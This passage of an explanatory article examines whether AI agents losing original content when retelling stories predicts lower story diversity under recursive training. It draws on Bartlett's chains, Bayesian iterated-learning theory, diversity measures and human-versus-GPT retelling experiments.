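# Iterated learning and recursive training: does the loss of original content in AI retelling predict a loss of story diversity?

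## Background: retelling chains, recursive training and two things that can be lost

When AI agents retell a story in turn, each rewriting the version it received, much of the original is soon lost. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) observed this with a short story about a lost key in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*. Another kind of loss can occur when developers train a new generative model on text that an older model wrote. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the best-known demonstration that, over repeated rounds of such training, rare material disappears and the outputs concentrate on what was most likely to begin with. Given the resemblance between these losses, if AI agents keep so little of the stories they retell, should we expect models trained on earlier models'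 outputs to tell fewer and fewer kinds of story?

That depends on how similar the two processes really are, and on what exactly goes missing in each.

### Passing a story along

The study of retelling goes back to the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett, whose 1932 book *Remembering* made serial reproduction famous. One person read a story and wrote it down from memory fifteen to thirty minutes later. The next person read only that written version and did the same, and so on. His best-known material was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American tale that his English readers found odd and disjointed. Near its end, a young man falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies. In one chain of readers, the something black became a black thing that flew out, then his soul, then his spirit, and was left out of the last version, in which he simply died.

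In *Experiments on Remembering* (1995 in the modern reissue), the chapter that introduces the method, Bartlett says the method is meant to study the combined effect of changes that many different people make. On this view, a rumour or story reaches a settled form in a group after a long series of people have retold it, and that form differs from one group to another.

In a transmission chain, as psychologists now call this kind of design, each participant's output becomes the next participant's input. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, likens it to the game of broken telephone. *Bartlett revisited* compared one person recalling the same word list repeatedly with several people passing the list on. The single person's recall of the studied words stayed constant, while recall along the chain fell markedly. Participants also supplied words that were closely associated with the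 list but had never been on it, and these held steady in both conditions.

### Putting a language model in the chain

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and writes by drawing one token after another according to those probabilities. Its weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and training adjusts them to fit a body of text. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, which affects what it writes but doesn't change its weights. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller set of texts. An instruction-tuned model is a base model, trained only to predict text, that has been trained further to follow instructions and suit human preferences.

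Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. It rescales the model's raw scores before they become probabilities (Xie and Hu, 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*). A value below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a value above 1 flattens it. Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 0.8 and its only rival 0.2. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and at temperature 2 they become 0.67 and 0.33.

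*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) applied Bartlett's design to large language models. Each agent received a text and a task (rephrase it, take inspiration from it, or continue it), and its output went to the next agent with the same task. The chains began from 20 human-written texts and ran for 50 steps, during which the models' weights did not change. A retelling chain is therefore a transmission chain in which agents pass on texts without being retrained.

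Bartlett's readers had to retell the story from memory, whereas a model has the whole text in its prompt and could, in principle, copy it word for word. So when a detail disappears from a model's retelling, the cause is an instruction that called for something other than a copy, the model's own tendencies, or both, rather than forgetting in the ordinary sense.

### Learning from the last learner

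Iterated learning is a more demanding kind of chain. *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory* (Kirby, Cornish and Smith, 2008) defines it as learning a behaviour by observing someone who learned it the same way. Language is the standard example. A child hears sentences, works out the rules behind them, and later produces new sentences that the next child learns from. The learner never hears everything the language could express, so they have to generalise from a sample. *Computational and Robotic Models of Early Language Development* (Oudeyer, Kachergis and Schueller, 2019) calls this limit the transmission bottleneck.

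Kirby and his co-workers ran a small-scale version of the process. They gave each of 27 pictures of coloured, moving shapes a random written label and trained a participant on about half of the pairs. The participant then had to label all 27 pictures, including the unseen ones, and those answers became the training material for the next participant. After ten generations, each of the four chains had between 2 and 5 distinct labels, down from 27. In one chain, the single word "tuge" covered everything that moved horizontally. The participants believed they were copying the language as best they could, so they did not intend to reduce the number of labels.

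In a second experiment, whenever a label stood for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those label-picture pairs in the next participant's training set. This time, between 12 and 23 distinct labels remained at the end. The learning task and the bottleneck were essentially the same as before, and the filter between generations accounted for most of the difference in results.

Recursive training has the same outline, with models as the learners. Developers fit a model to a corpus, the model generates a new corpus, and they fit the next model wholly or partly to that. Generated text that serves as training material goes by the name of synthetic data. Xie and Hu write the training mixture at round $t$ as

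$$D_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,D_0 + \lambda_t\,p_{\theta_t},$$

where $D_0$ is the distribution of human data, $p_{\theta_t}$ is the distribution of the current model's outputs, and $\lambda_t$ is the synthetic share. With $\lambda_t = 1$ each model learns from its predecessor alone. Model collapse is the degradation that can follow, chiefly the loss of rare material and of diversity.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the simplest cause of loss with a die. Someone rolls a fair die ten times, then weights a new die to match the results. If no 2 came up, the new die will never show a 2, and neither will any later die in the chain. Ten rolls of a fair die miss at least one face about 73 percent of the time. This kind of random loss is called drift, and it happens because each generation is a finite sample of the last.

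Side by side, the two processes look like this:

| | Retelling chain | Recursive training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A fixed model $M$ turns text $s(t)$ into $s(t+1)$ | Model $M(t)$ is the result of fitting to corpus $C(t)$; it then generates $C(t+1)$ |
| What passes on | Usually a single text | A whole corpus |
| What changes | The text | The corpus and the weights |

The last row matters most. If a dragon drops out of a story halfway down a retelling chain, the model at the next step can still write about dragons, and one may well reappear. In a purely synthetic training loop, however, once dragons drop out of the corpus, the next model has no examples of them to learn from. Fine-tuning lessens this effect, because each round may start from a model whose original training data included many dragons. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction.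 It treats repeated rewriting as the repeated application of one fixed transformation, and notes that this setting does not rule out an increase in sentence diversity.

### Retention and diversity

"Loss" can refer to a drop in retention or in diversity. Retention is how much of a particular original text is still present after some number of steps. Diversity is how much the texts in a set differ from one another, so it can be measured even when the originals are unknown.

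A simple index makes the difference concrete. Sort the stories by theme, let $p_i$ be the share of stories on theme $i$, and compute

$$H = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

This is the probability that two stories, drawn at random with replacement, have different themes. Ecologists use the same formula for species.

In a set of 100 stories on 100 different themes, each share is 0.01, the squares add up to 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and $H$ is 0.99. If agents copy every story faithfully, retention is complete and $H$ stays at 0.99. If they instead replace the stories with 100 new ones, each on a different new theme, retention is zero but $H$ is still 0.99. If they replace all 100 with stories on one new theme, retention is again zero, but the only share is 1 and $H$ falls to 0.

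So 100 stories with a retention score of zero can have the highest possible diversity or none at all. It is much safer to infer from high retention that diversity has been preserved. Perfect copying cannot reduce diversity, and even partial copying limits the loss. If half of the 100 stories survive unchanged and the rest all turn into a single theme, $H$ is still about 0.74. But copying preserves only the diversity that was already there, so a hundred faithful copies of one story have complete retention and an $H$ of 0.

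Retention also has to be measured against a fixed point. Late in some chains of Kirby and colleagues' first experiment, participants reproduced their predecessor's labels without error, so retention from one step to the next was perfect. But most of the original labels had disappeared by then, and the surviving language was easy to pass on partly because it had so few words.

Because the index squares each theme's share, rare themes barely affect it, which is a weakness when studying model collapse. In a set of 1,000 stories with 99 on each of ten common themes and one on each of ten rare themes, $H$ is 0.902. If the rare stories are replaced by one more story on each common theme, the number of themes falls from 20 to 10, but $H$ falls only to 0.900. Measuring the loss of unusual stories therefore requires a count of themes as well as the index.

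### One lineage or many

A lineage is everything that descends from one starting text or one starting corpus. Diversity within a lineage can be quite different from diversity across independent lineages. If ten lineages each end up producing a single theme, $H$ is 0 within every lineage. For the pooled stories, $H$ is also 0 if the lineages all share the same theme, but 0.9 if each has a different one. Bartlett's remark that settled forms vary from group to group describes the second case, where each group becomes uniform but remains distinct from the others.

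The label counts from the artificial-language experiment are counts within lineages. They leave open whether the four chains converged on similar languages.

A retelling chain usually carries one text at a time, so researchers can measure diversity at a given step only by running many chains and comparing their texts. Perez and colleagues did this with 100 texts per step (20 starting texts, five runs each). A recursive training loop carries an entire corpus, so researchers can measure diversity within a single run. Diversity across retelling chains and diversity within one line of models are therefore different measurements, and one may fall without the other.

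### How to tell whether two stories differ

$H$ presupposes that someone has already sorted the stories into themes. Most experiments skip the sorting and compute a distance between texts instead.

The measures that are easiest to compute are based on words. Shiiku and colleagues compared the words in every pair of stories using TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it occurs in one story and the fewer other stories contain it. Xie and Hu list a fall in the number of distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) among the warning signs of collapse. For very short strings, such as the labels in the artificial languages, one can count the letters that must change to turn one string into another. Word measures are transparent and easy to repeat, but they miss paraphrase. A story about a man who hunts for his key and finds that the cat had it has the same plot as one about a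 widow who searches for her ring and finds it in a magpie's nest, but the words are almost entirely different. A measure that ignores word order can also make the opposite error, treating "The cat hid the key from John" and "John hid the key from the cat" as the same event because they contain exactly the same words.

An embedding addresses part of the problem. It is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two lists then serves as an estimate of how different the texts are. This handles paraphrase better, but texts that share subject matter and tone also tend to get similar lists, so two space adventures with unrelated plots may be close together. The distances also have no natural unit, and another embedding model may rank the same pairs differently.

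The most direct way to test whether models tell fewer *kinds* of story is to have people, or a model standing in for them, judge whether two stories share their central events or their ending. These judgements are slow to collect, ignore differences of style, and depend on how finely the judges sort. The stories about the key and the ring count as one theme if the category is "something lost turns up again", but as two if the categories are "lost keys" and "lost rings". The finer sorting raises $H$ although neither story has changed. Shiiku and colleagues described their TF-IDF measure as one of semantic similarity and drew a separate map of the stories from embeddings. Neither method counts plots, so a change in their diversity scores could reflect new stories, new vocabulary for old stories, or both.

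## What iterated-learning theory predicts

The original story enters a chain only at the start, while the preferences of whoever passes it on affect every step. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, showed that under certain assumptions the long-run outcome depends only on what the learners expected before they saw any data, not on what the first learner saw. They studied language, but suggested that the same should hold for legends, religious concepts and social norms.

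### Why a chain converges to the prior

A Bayesian learner has a set of hypotheses $h$ about what produced the data $d$. The hypotheses might be different languages, or different ways a story could end. The prior $P(h)$ is the probability the learner gives each hypothesis beforehand, and the likelihood $P(d\mid h)$ is the probability of the data if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the data:

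$$P(h\mid d)=\frac{P(d\mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)},\qquad P(d)=\sum_h P(d\mid h)\,P(h).$$

Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits, the learning method and experience from other domains. A hypothesis with a low prior takes a lot of evidence to accept.

Their simplest learner is a sampler, which picks one hypothesis at random, weighted by posterior probability. If a hypothesis has a posterior probability of 0.8, the sampler picks it 80 percent of the time. The sampler then produces new data from the hypothesis it picked, and the next learner sees only those data.

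So a learner's hypothesis depends on the previous learner's hypothesis only through the data that pass between them. If the previous learner held hypothesis $j$, the probability that the next one adopts $i$ is

$$Q(i\mid j)=\sum_d P(i\mid d)\,P(d\mid j).$$

A process like this, where the next state depends only on the current one, is a Markov chain. Its stationary distribution is the one that another step leaves unchanged.

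Now suppose that the previous learner's hypothesis is a draw from the prior. Their data then have overall probability $P(d)$, by the definition above, and the next learner adopts $i$ with probability

$$\sum_d P(i\mid d)\,P(d)=\sum_d P(d\mid i)\,P(i)=P(i)\sum_d P(d\mid i)=P(i).$$

The first equality is Bayes' rule with both sides multiplied by $P(d)$. The last equality holds because the probabilities of all possible data add up to 1. If one learner's hypothesis follows the prior, so does the next learner's, which makes the prior a stationary distribution of the chain.

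For a chain to converge to the prior from any starting point, it has to be ergodic, meaning that it can get from any hypothesis to any other in some number of steps and doesn't cycle through them with a fixed period. A finite ergodic chain approaches its one stationary distribution wherever it starts. Griffiths and Kalish noticed that alternating between drawing a hypothesis given the data and drawing data given the hypothesis is Gibbs sampling, a method statisticians use to sample from complicated distributions. Results about Gibbs sampling therefore apply to iterated learning, including the result that the distance to the prior shrinks geometrically with the number of learners.

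Perfect copying breaks the ergodicity condition. If each hypothesis produces data that no other hypothesis could have produced, every learner recovers the predecessor's hypothesis exactly and the chain never leaves its starting point. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes an experiment by Tamariz and Kirby in which participants reproduced an abstract drawing, each working from the previous participant's version. When participants drew from memory, the drawings became steadily simpler over the generations, as measured by the size of the compressed image files. When they could copy directly, with the drawing in view, errors still built up, but the drawings remained as complex as the original.

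Unless learners copy perfectly, the amount of data each one sees affects how long a chain takes to reach the prior, but not the long-run result. Griffiths and Kalish simulated learners who chose among 260 tiny languages. Four were compositional, meaning that each part of a signal stood for part of the meaning, and the other 256 paired signals with meanings arbitrarily. Learners who saw ten examples kept the same language for longer stretches than learners who saw one, but in the long run each language appeared about as often as its prior probability implied, regardless of the number of examples.

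The proof also assumes that all learners share the same hypotheses and prior, and produce data in the same way. Each must learn from a single predecessor, know how likely each hypothesis is to produce any given data, and receive nothing from outside the chain. If learners also received fresh samples of human stories, those stories would influence every step, as the prior does, so the prior alone would not necessarily determine the outcome.

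### Two endings

A small example shows how convergence to the prior affects diversity. Suppose a story can end happily or sadly, and every learner has a prior of 0.7 for happy and 0.3 for sad. Each learner hears one remark about the ending, which is right 60 percent of the time. The learner then decides how the story ends and passes on a remark that matches that decision 60 percent of the time.

After a remark that the ending is happy, the posterior probability of a happy ending is 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12) = 0.78. After a remark that it is sad, the probability is 0.28/(0.28 + 0.18) = 0.61. A sampler whose predecessor chose the happy ending will therefore choose it too with probability 0.6 × 0.78 + 0.4 × 0.61 = 0.71. If the predecessor chose the sad ending, the sampler will choose the happy one with probability 0.4 × 0.78 + 0.6 × 0.61 = 0.68. With these probabilities, the expected share of happy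 endings stays constant from one generation to the next only at 0.70, as the theorem implies.

Each chain holds one ending at a time, so the 70/30 split describes many separate chains at the same step. The diversity across those chains is $H$ = 1 − 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.42. Whether this is a loss depends on how the original stories ended. Diversity falls from 0.50 to 0.42 if half of them ended happily, but rises from 0 to 0.42 if all of them ended sadly.

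A different kind of learner, a maximiser, always adopts the hypothesis with the highest posterior. In this example, "happy" has the highest posterior after either remark, so every maximiser adopts it and $H$ is 0 after one step.

In one intermediate case, the learner squares the posterior probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which is equivalent to setting a temperature of 0.5. The learner then favours the most probable hypothesis without always choosing it.

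| Learner | Chooses "happy" after a happy remark | Chooses "happy" after a sad remark | Long-run split | $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampler | 78% | 61% | 70/30 | 0.42 |
| Sampler at temperature 0.5 | 92% | 71% | 83/17 | 0.28 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 100% | 100/0 | 0 |

All three kinds of learner lose the original. For samplers, after two steps the chance of a happy ending is within 0.1 percentage points of 70 percent, whichever ending the original had. So the loss of the original does not predict $H$, which ranges from 0 to 0.42 across the rows.

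The speed at which chains forget the original ending also doesn't predict how diverse their endings will be. If the remarks are right 90 percent of the time instead of 60, the original ending's influence on samplers shrinks by about 40 percent per learner instead of 97 percent. The chains retain the original ending for much longer, but they still settle at 70/30.

### Why maximisers are harder to predict

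With the more accurate remarks, a sad remark lowers the posterior for "happy" to 0.21, so a maximiser believes whatever they hear. Because remarks are wrong equally often in both directions, the endings settle at 50/50 and $H$ is 0.50, which is more diversity than the samplers have. Maximisers therefore eliminate the less likely option only when the data are too weak to overturn the prior. With a prior of 0.7, this happens when remarks are right less than 70 percent of the time.

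Griffiths and Kalish found the same pattern in their two-language case, where the long-run share of each language was identical over a wide range of priors. That share depended on which language the prior favoured, how often the two languages agreed, and how noisy the data were.

The central argument of *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language* (Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths, 2007) is that if learners maximise, a weak preference in individuals can become a near-universal feature of the languages they pass on. An earlier conference paper of the same title (Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, 2006) gives an example. Each language assigns each of four meanings to one of four classes, much as verbs belong to conjugations, and a fully regular language puts all four meanings in one class. The learners' prior favoured regularity only slightly, making any one fully regular language 1.7 times as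 likely as any one fully irregular language. Together, the fully regular languages had a prior probability of about 2 percent, but they made up 58 percent of the long-run outcome with ten examples per generation, 70 percent with six, and 84 percent with three.

Samplers with the same prior would have ended at 2 percent in all three cases. For maximisers, the bottleneck matters a great deal, because a learner who sees few examples is less likely to see the exceptions and applies the rule instead. Even with three examples, the lineages would not all have agreed, because there are four equally likely fully regular languages, one for each class. Two fully regular lineages would use different classes three times out of four.

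Dowman and colleagues made this comparison because earlier computer simulations had shown a strong effect of the bottleneck, whereas the theorem for samplers implied none. Griffiths and Kalish point out that many of the learning programs in those simulations amount to maximising. They count gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, among the methods that can be interpreted this way. This gives only limited reason to expect amplification in recursive training, because a trained language model samples from a distribution over story endings rather than settling on a single hypothesis about how a story ends.

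### When the hypothesis is itself a mixture

A learner can also infer a proportion. Let $x$ be the share of happy endings in a body of stories, and let the learner estimate $x$ from a sample. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, sets out a model of this kind by Florencia Reali and Thomas Griffiths, originally about how often speakers use competing words for the same meaning. With two options, the prior is a Beta distribution:

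$$P(x)\propto x^{\gamma-1}(1-x)^{\gamma-1}.$$

When $\gamma=1$, the learner considers all shares of happy endings equally likely. When $\gamma$ is below 1, the learner expects nearly all endings to be happy or nearly all to be sad, and when it is above 1, the learner expects a mixture. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more than two options.

After seeing $n$ happy endings in $N$ stories, a learner in this model adopts the posterior mean, $(n+\gamma)/(N+2\gamma)$, as its own share of happy endings. With $\gamma=0.1$ and nine happy endings in ten stories, that share is 9.1/10.2 = 0.89, slightly less lopsided than the sample. So no individual learner exaggerates the majority, yet a lineage of such learners becomes uniform.

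This happens because the samples are small. A learner who estimates the share of happy stories at 0.89 and writes ten stories has about a 32 percent chance of making all ten happy. If all ten are happy, the next learner estimates 10.1/10.2 = 0.99 and has a 91 percent chance of writing another ten happy stories. With a prior that favors a mixture, such as $\gamma=10$, ten happy stories out of ten give an estimate of only 20/30 = 0.67, and sad endings soon return. Blythe explains that this model is mathematically equivalent to genetic drift with mutation, where $\gamma$ sets the mutation rate.

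If the learners instead sample $x$ from the posterior, the theorem applies directly and the values of $x$ across lineages come to follow the prior. The average diversity within a lineage is then $\gamma/(2\gamma+1)$. Happy and sad are interchangeable in this prior, so they are equally common once all the lineages are pooled:

| $\gamma$ | Average $H$ within a lineage | $H$ of all lineages pooled |
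|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

In the top row, the stories within one lineage almost all end happily or almost all end sadly, but taking one story from each of many lineages gives an even mix of the two endings. A single line of recursively trained models corresponds to one lineage, and a set of separate retelling chains corresponds to many lineages pooled together.

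### Experiments with people

The clearest test of convergence used a task where psychologists already knew what people expect. Each of 288 psychology students learned a function that matched the width of a horizontal bar to the height of a vertical bar. The student then gave heights for 50 widths, half of them new, and these answers were used to train the next student. The students formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains began with a rising straight line, eight with a falling line, eight with a U-shaped curve and eight with random pairs.

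Earlier experiments had shown that people find rising straight lines easiest to learn. By the end, 28 of the 32 chains had settled on a rising line, usually within a few generations. Three had settled on a falling line, and one had not settled. If each kind of function counts as a type, $H$ across the chains fell from 0.75 to 0.22.

This is good evidence that the starting material loses its influence and that people's expectations replace it, but it is weaker evidence for the exact theorem. Samplers with a prior of about 0.9 for rising lines would produce such a result, but so would maximisers with a much milder preference. Nine generations are also too few to measure the long-run distribution in detail.

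Reali and Griffiths ran a chain experiment on word frequencies, the case their model describes. Each person learned two words for the same object, and the next person learned from how often they used each word. Over the generations, the words' shares moved towards 0 or 1, so one word took over. In terms of the Beta model, people behaved as if $\gamma$ were below 1, meaning they favoured using one word most of the time. The experiment is useful because this preference is hard to detect in a single learner, whose estimate stays close to the sample. Zhu and Griffiths (2024) later ran chains of proportion estimates with a language model and compared the results with this human pattern in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*.

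Earlier simulations had led Kirby and colleagues to expect their artificial languages to become compositional, with parts of a word standing for colour, shape or movement. Instead, the languages lost most of their labels. Kirby calls these languages degenerate and attributes them to a general preference for simplicity. The simplest possible language has one word for everything, and nothing in the first version of the experiment penalised ambiguity.

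A 2015 follow-up gave participants a reason to keep words distinct. Two people learned the same language and then played a game in which one typed a label and the other had to pick the right picture from several. The pictures combined three shapes with four textures. The next pair trained on the labels one player used at the end of the game. These chains produced compositional languages, with one part of the word for the shape and another for the texture. When the same two people kept playing with no new learners, the original random labels hardly changed.

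The researchers got matching results in a simulation whose learners had an explicit prior for languages with short descriptions. Learning alone led to degenerate languages, communication alone preserved arbitrary ones, and the combination led to compositional ones. The simulation matters because the human participants already spoke compositional languages and might have brought that habit into the experiment. Kirby concludes that learning pushes languages to compress, while communication pushes them to keep things distinguishable. For stories, this implies that a preference for simple or familiar plots need not reduce diversity if something in the process also rewards differences between stories.

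Another experiment that Kirby describes is relevant to diversity within and between chains. Participants watched sequences of twelve coloured lights and reproduced each one straight away. Each chain passed on 60 sequences, which were random at the start. Over the generations, the sequences within a chain came to share recurring chunks, which made them easier to reproduce. New participants later found sets of sequences drawn from several chains harder to reproduce than sets drawn from one. Each chain had developed its own style, much as Bartlett expected of stories in different groups.

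### Learners with different priors or several teachers

Real storytellers don't share one prior, and AI agents may not either if they run on different models. According to Kirby, in most Bayesian models of iterated learning the prior influences the outcome, but the outcome doesn't match it exactly. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021), a simulation study of language change in social networks, reviews an earlier finding by Navarro and colleagues, known as "extremists win", that when learners with different biases share a chain, the outcome mostly reflects those with the stronger biases.

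The two-endings example shows how this can happen. Suppose each remark is right 90 percent of the time and every learner is a sampler. Half the learners have a prior of 0.6 for a happy ending, half have a prior of 0.01, and they appear in the chain in random order. The average prior is 0.305, but only about 18 percent of endings are happy in the long run. The moderate learners usually accept a sad ending when they hear of one, while the others accept a happy ending only 8 percent of the time when they hear of one.

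The theorem can also hold with many learners. Griffiths and Kalish showed that if each member of a very large population learns from one randomly chosen member, the share of the population that holds each hypothesis converges to the prior. This may not hold when learners hear from several people at once but still assume that a single hypothesis lies behind everything they hear.

Suppose each sampler has a prior of 0.6 for a happy ending and hears three remarks, each right 90 percent of the time. In the long run, 60 percent of endings are happy if all three remarks come from the same predecessor, and about 90 percent are if they come from three different people in a very large population. The majority grows in the second case because the learner treats two happy remarks and one sad one as a happy ending with one mistake, when one of the three people may really have told a sad version.

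With a prior of 0.5, the final share of happy endings in such a population still depends on the initial share. If 60 percent of endings are happy initially, the share rises to about 83 percent and stays there, and if 40 percent are happy, it falls to about 17 percent. Diversity drops from 0.48 to 0.28 in both cases, although the prior favours neither ending.

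## Stories retold by AI agents and by people

The lost-key experiment ran with people alone, with AI agents alone and with both together. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, the newer version of their paper, that the AI agents kept the least of the original story but produced the most varied versions on average. If losing the original story meant losing diversity, the AI agents' versions should have been the most similar.

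### The lost-key experiment

The starting story is three sentences long. John reaches his front door, can't find his key, searches his pockets and slumps against the door. Then he hears a jingle from inside, where his cat has been playing with the key.

Each network was a 5 × 5 grid that started from this one story and ran for 25 iterations. In each iteration, the participant at every position chose a story from a neighbouring position and rewrote it. The new version went to the neighbours in the next iteration. People and agents received the same instruction: "Please creatively elaborate on the story, adding your own details and ideas". Each person took part only once, and the researchers didn't tell them that some stories might come from an AI. All agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

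The human-only and AI-only conditions each produced 625 stories, exactly enough to fill 25 positions for 25 iterations, so each condition appears to consist of a single network. This is a weakness because stories in a network influence one another, and one early turn towards outer space could affect all the later stories. The paper describes the mixed condition as half people and half agents, but its totals (254 people and, by subtraction, 371 calls to GPT-4o) make it about 41 percent people.

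A separate group of 100 people rated the stories for creativity from 1 to 5. They were not given a definition of creativity and did not know who had written each story. Each person rated 20 stories, so there was roughly one rating per story. To measure diversity, the researchers divided the run into five blocks of five iterations and used TF-IDF to compare the words of all the stories within each block. A lower average similarity gives a higher diversity score.

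| Network | Mean creativity | Mean diversity | Change in diversity, first to last | "John", "cat" and "keys" still present at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 3.57 | 0.880 | −0.034 | No |
| Mixed | 2.33 | 0.860 | +0.098 | No |
| Human-only | 2.48 | 0.823 | Not given | Yes |

In the AI-only network, words such as "dreams", "danced" and "celestial" appeared and then persisted. People introduced new characters (Amanda, David and Tom), but their stories stayed close to the one about the key.

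So the ranking by diversity is the opposite of what the simple inference predicts, and the decline in the AI-only network doesn't change that. If diversity changed at a roughly steady rate, it fell from about 0.90 to 0.86 in the AI-only network, still above the human-only average, and rose from about 0.81 to 0.91 in the mixed network.

The AI-only stories' rated creativity rose by 0.46 points over the run even as the stories became more alike. In their review of the field, *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) trace much of the disagreement about AI and culture to confusing the novelty of a single work with the diversity of a set. A rater may find a story about a celestial dance creative even if the neighbouring stories are also about celestial dances.

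### What a shared starting story does to the score

Every story in the experiment descends from the same text, so any two versions that keep John, the cat and the key share those words. Dropping these words makes the versions less alike, whatever replaces them. The design itself therefore links low retention to high diversity.

A simple model separates this effect from the variety of what participants add. The similarity measure treats a story as a list of word weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1. Let $R$ be the share of that total that comes from words in the starting story, and suppose every version keeps the same ones. Let $c$ be the average similarity of the words that participants added. Two versions then have a similarity of $R+(1-R)c$, and the diversity is

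$$D_{\text{one seed}} = 1-R-(1-R)c=(1-R)(1-c).$$

Now suppose each story descends from a different original, and these originals have no words in common. Keeping the original no longer creates any overlap, so the similarity is only $(1-R)c$ and the diversity is

$$D_{\text{many seeds}} = 1-(1-R)c.$$

With $c=0.12$, the two cases look like this:

| Retention $R$ | Diversity, one shared seed | Diversity, many different seeds |
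|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Retaining original content lowers diversity when everyone starts from the same story and raises it when everyone starts from a different one. A training corpus is much closer to the second case because it starts with many stories, so the high diversity of the AI-only network is no reason to expect that forgetting would make a corpus more varied. If nothing is retained, the starting stories no longer matter, and diversity depends only on how similar the replacements are to each other.

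Under this model, we also can't tell from the average scores whether people or agents invented more varied material. For example, $R=0.16$ and $c=0.02$ give a diversity of 0.82, as in the human-only network, while $R=0$ and $c=0.12$ give 0.88, as in the AI-only network. With these values, the people's additions would be more varied even though their stories score lower overall. The values are hypothetical, and Shiiku and colleagues don't separate the two components. Removing the words of the starting story before comparing the versions would be an easy way to separate them.

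The AI-only decline of 0.034 is easier to interpret. With one shared seed, losing more of it can only raise diversity, so the decline must have another cause. The added material probably became more alike, and the persistence of space-related words supports this. If the original had already disappeared, the decline corresponds to an equal rise in $c$, from about 0.10 to 0.14, which is modest convergence over 25 iterations.

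Rewriting may not be the only cause of the spread of cosmic themes. Participants also chose which neighbour's story to use, so several of them could rewrite the same appealing story in the next iteration and spread its theme across the grid. Choosing cosmic stories more often would affect the word counts in the same way as adding cosmic details when rewriting. A chain in which each participant receives only one story would isolate the effect of rewriting.

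The word-based score misses paraphrase, such as "celestial" for "cosmic", so it may understate how far the AI stories converged. Human-only and AI-only stories formed distinct clusters on the embedding map, but the researchers didn't calculate diversity from the embeddings. Each block of five iterations also includes some comparisons between a story and its own ancestors, which again lowers the score of anyone who keeps the original. This is a minor issue because these comparisons make up only about 250 of the 7,750 pairs in a block.

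Shiiku and colleagues note that the choice of model, its temperature and the wording of the prompt may have affected their results.

### Elaborating and plain retelling

Anyone told to elaborate creatively on a story and add their own ideas will naturally move away from the original, and GPT-4o may have taken this instruction further than people did. Youngblood and colleagues conclude more generally from the experiment that people preserve what they receive, while models discard it. But Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024), in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*, found nearly the opposite.

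The researchers used 116 short stories that people had written to be happy, mildly happy, mildly sad or sad. Readers spent at least 40 seconds on a story, knowing that they would have to remember it and tell it to another person "in your own words", and then wrote it down on the next page. Each story passed through three people in turn. The researchers also gave the same stories and instructions to an early version of ChatGPT, which they call ChatGPT3, using different accounts so that it had no access to earlier versions of a story.

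ChatGPT reduced each story to a short summary in the first retelling and changed little after that, mostly replacing words with synonyms. People shortened the stories gradually, and about 55 to 60 percent of the concepts in each of their retellings were new. The researchers counted concepts with WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, so the new concepts reflect more than changes in wording.

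One of the stories is about a lonely older man whose wife is often away looking after their grandchild. He tries to talk politics with his neighbours, who say they have work to do. All three ChatGPT versions keep the man, his loneliness and the busy neighbours. In the third human version, the main character is the wife. She cares for both her husband and the grandchild, but prefers to be with the grandchild because she and her husband fight over politics. This version leaves out the neighbours and invents the couple's quarrel.

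The model may have kept so much here and so little in the lost-key experiment because it was asked to retell a story here and to elaborate on one there. If so, the model follows whichever the instruction favours, keeping content or adding it, more fully than people, who do some of both in either case. Human behaviour in the two experiments is also less contradictory than it seems, because "John" and "keys" can survive many rewrites while most other words change.

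This explanation is plausible, but these two experiments don't test it because they differ in too many other ways. In Breithaupt and colleagues' experiment, people retold the stories from memory, whereas ChatGPT had the text in its prompt. The chains had three steps instead of 25, and no one chose between stories. The two experiments also used different models, and a result from such an early version of ChatGPT is weak evidence about current ones. A proper test would give both instructions to the same people and the same model, with the same stories.

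Still, the study is enough to show that retention isn't always low when AI retells stories. It also measured one kind of diversity, the variation in how happy the stories were. Other people rated each version, and the researchers estimated that the 116 stories became practically no more alike in happiness over the three retellings, whether people or ChatGPT retold them. More than half the concepts in each human retelling were new, yet happy and sad stories kept their tone. Here the originals did differ from one another, and losing much of their content didn't reduce their emotional range. The evidence covers one property over three steps, so it can't rule out a loss of plots or a slower convergence.

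### Chains that share only a writing prompt

The ranking of people and AI reverses when there is no shared starting story. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had chains of either six people or six separate instances of GPT-4 Turbo produce stories in stages, with the goal of making each story as creative as possible. The first contributor planned the story, the second wrote a draft, and the other four took turns reviewing and revising it, for two rounds.

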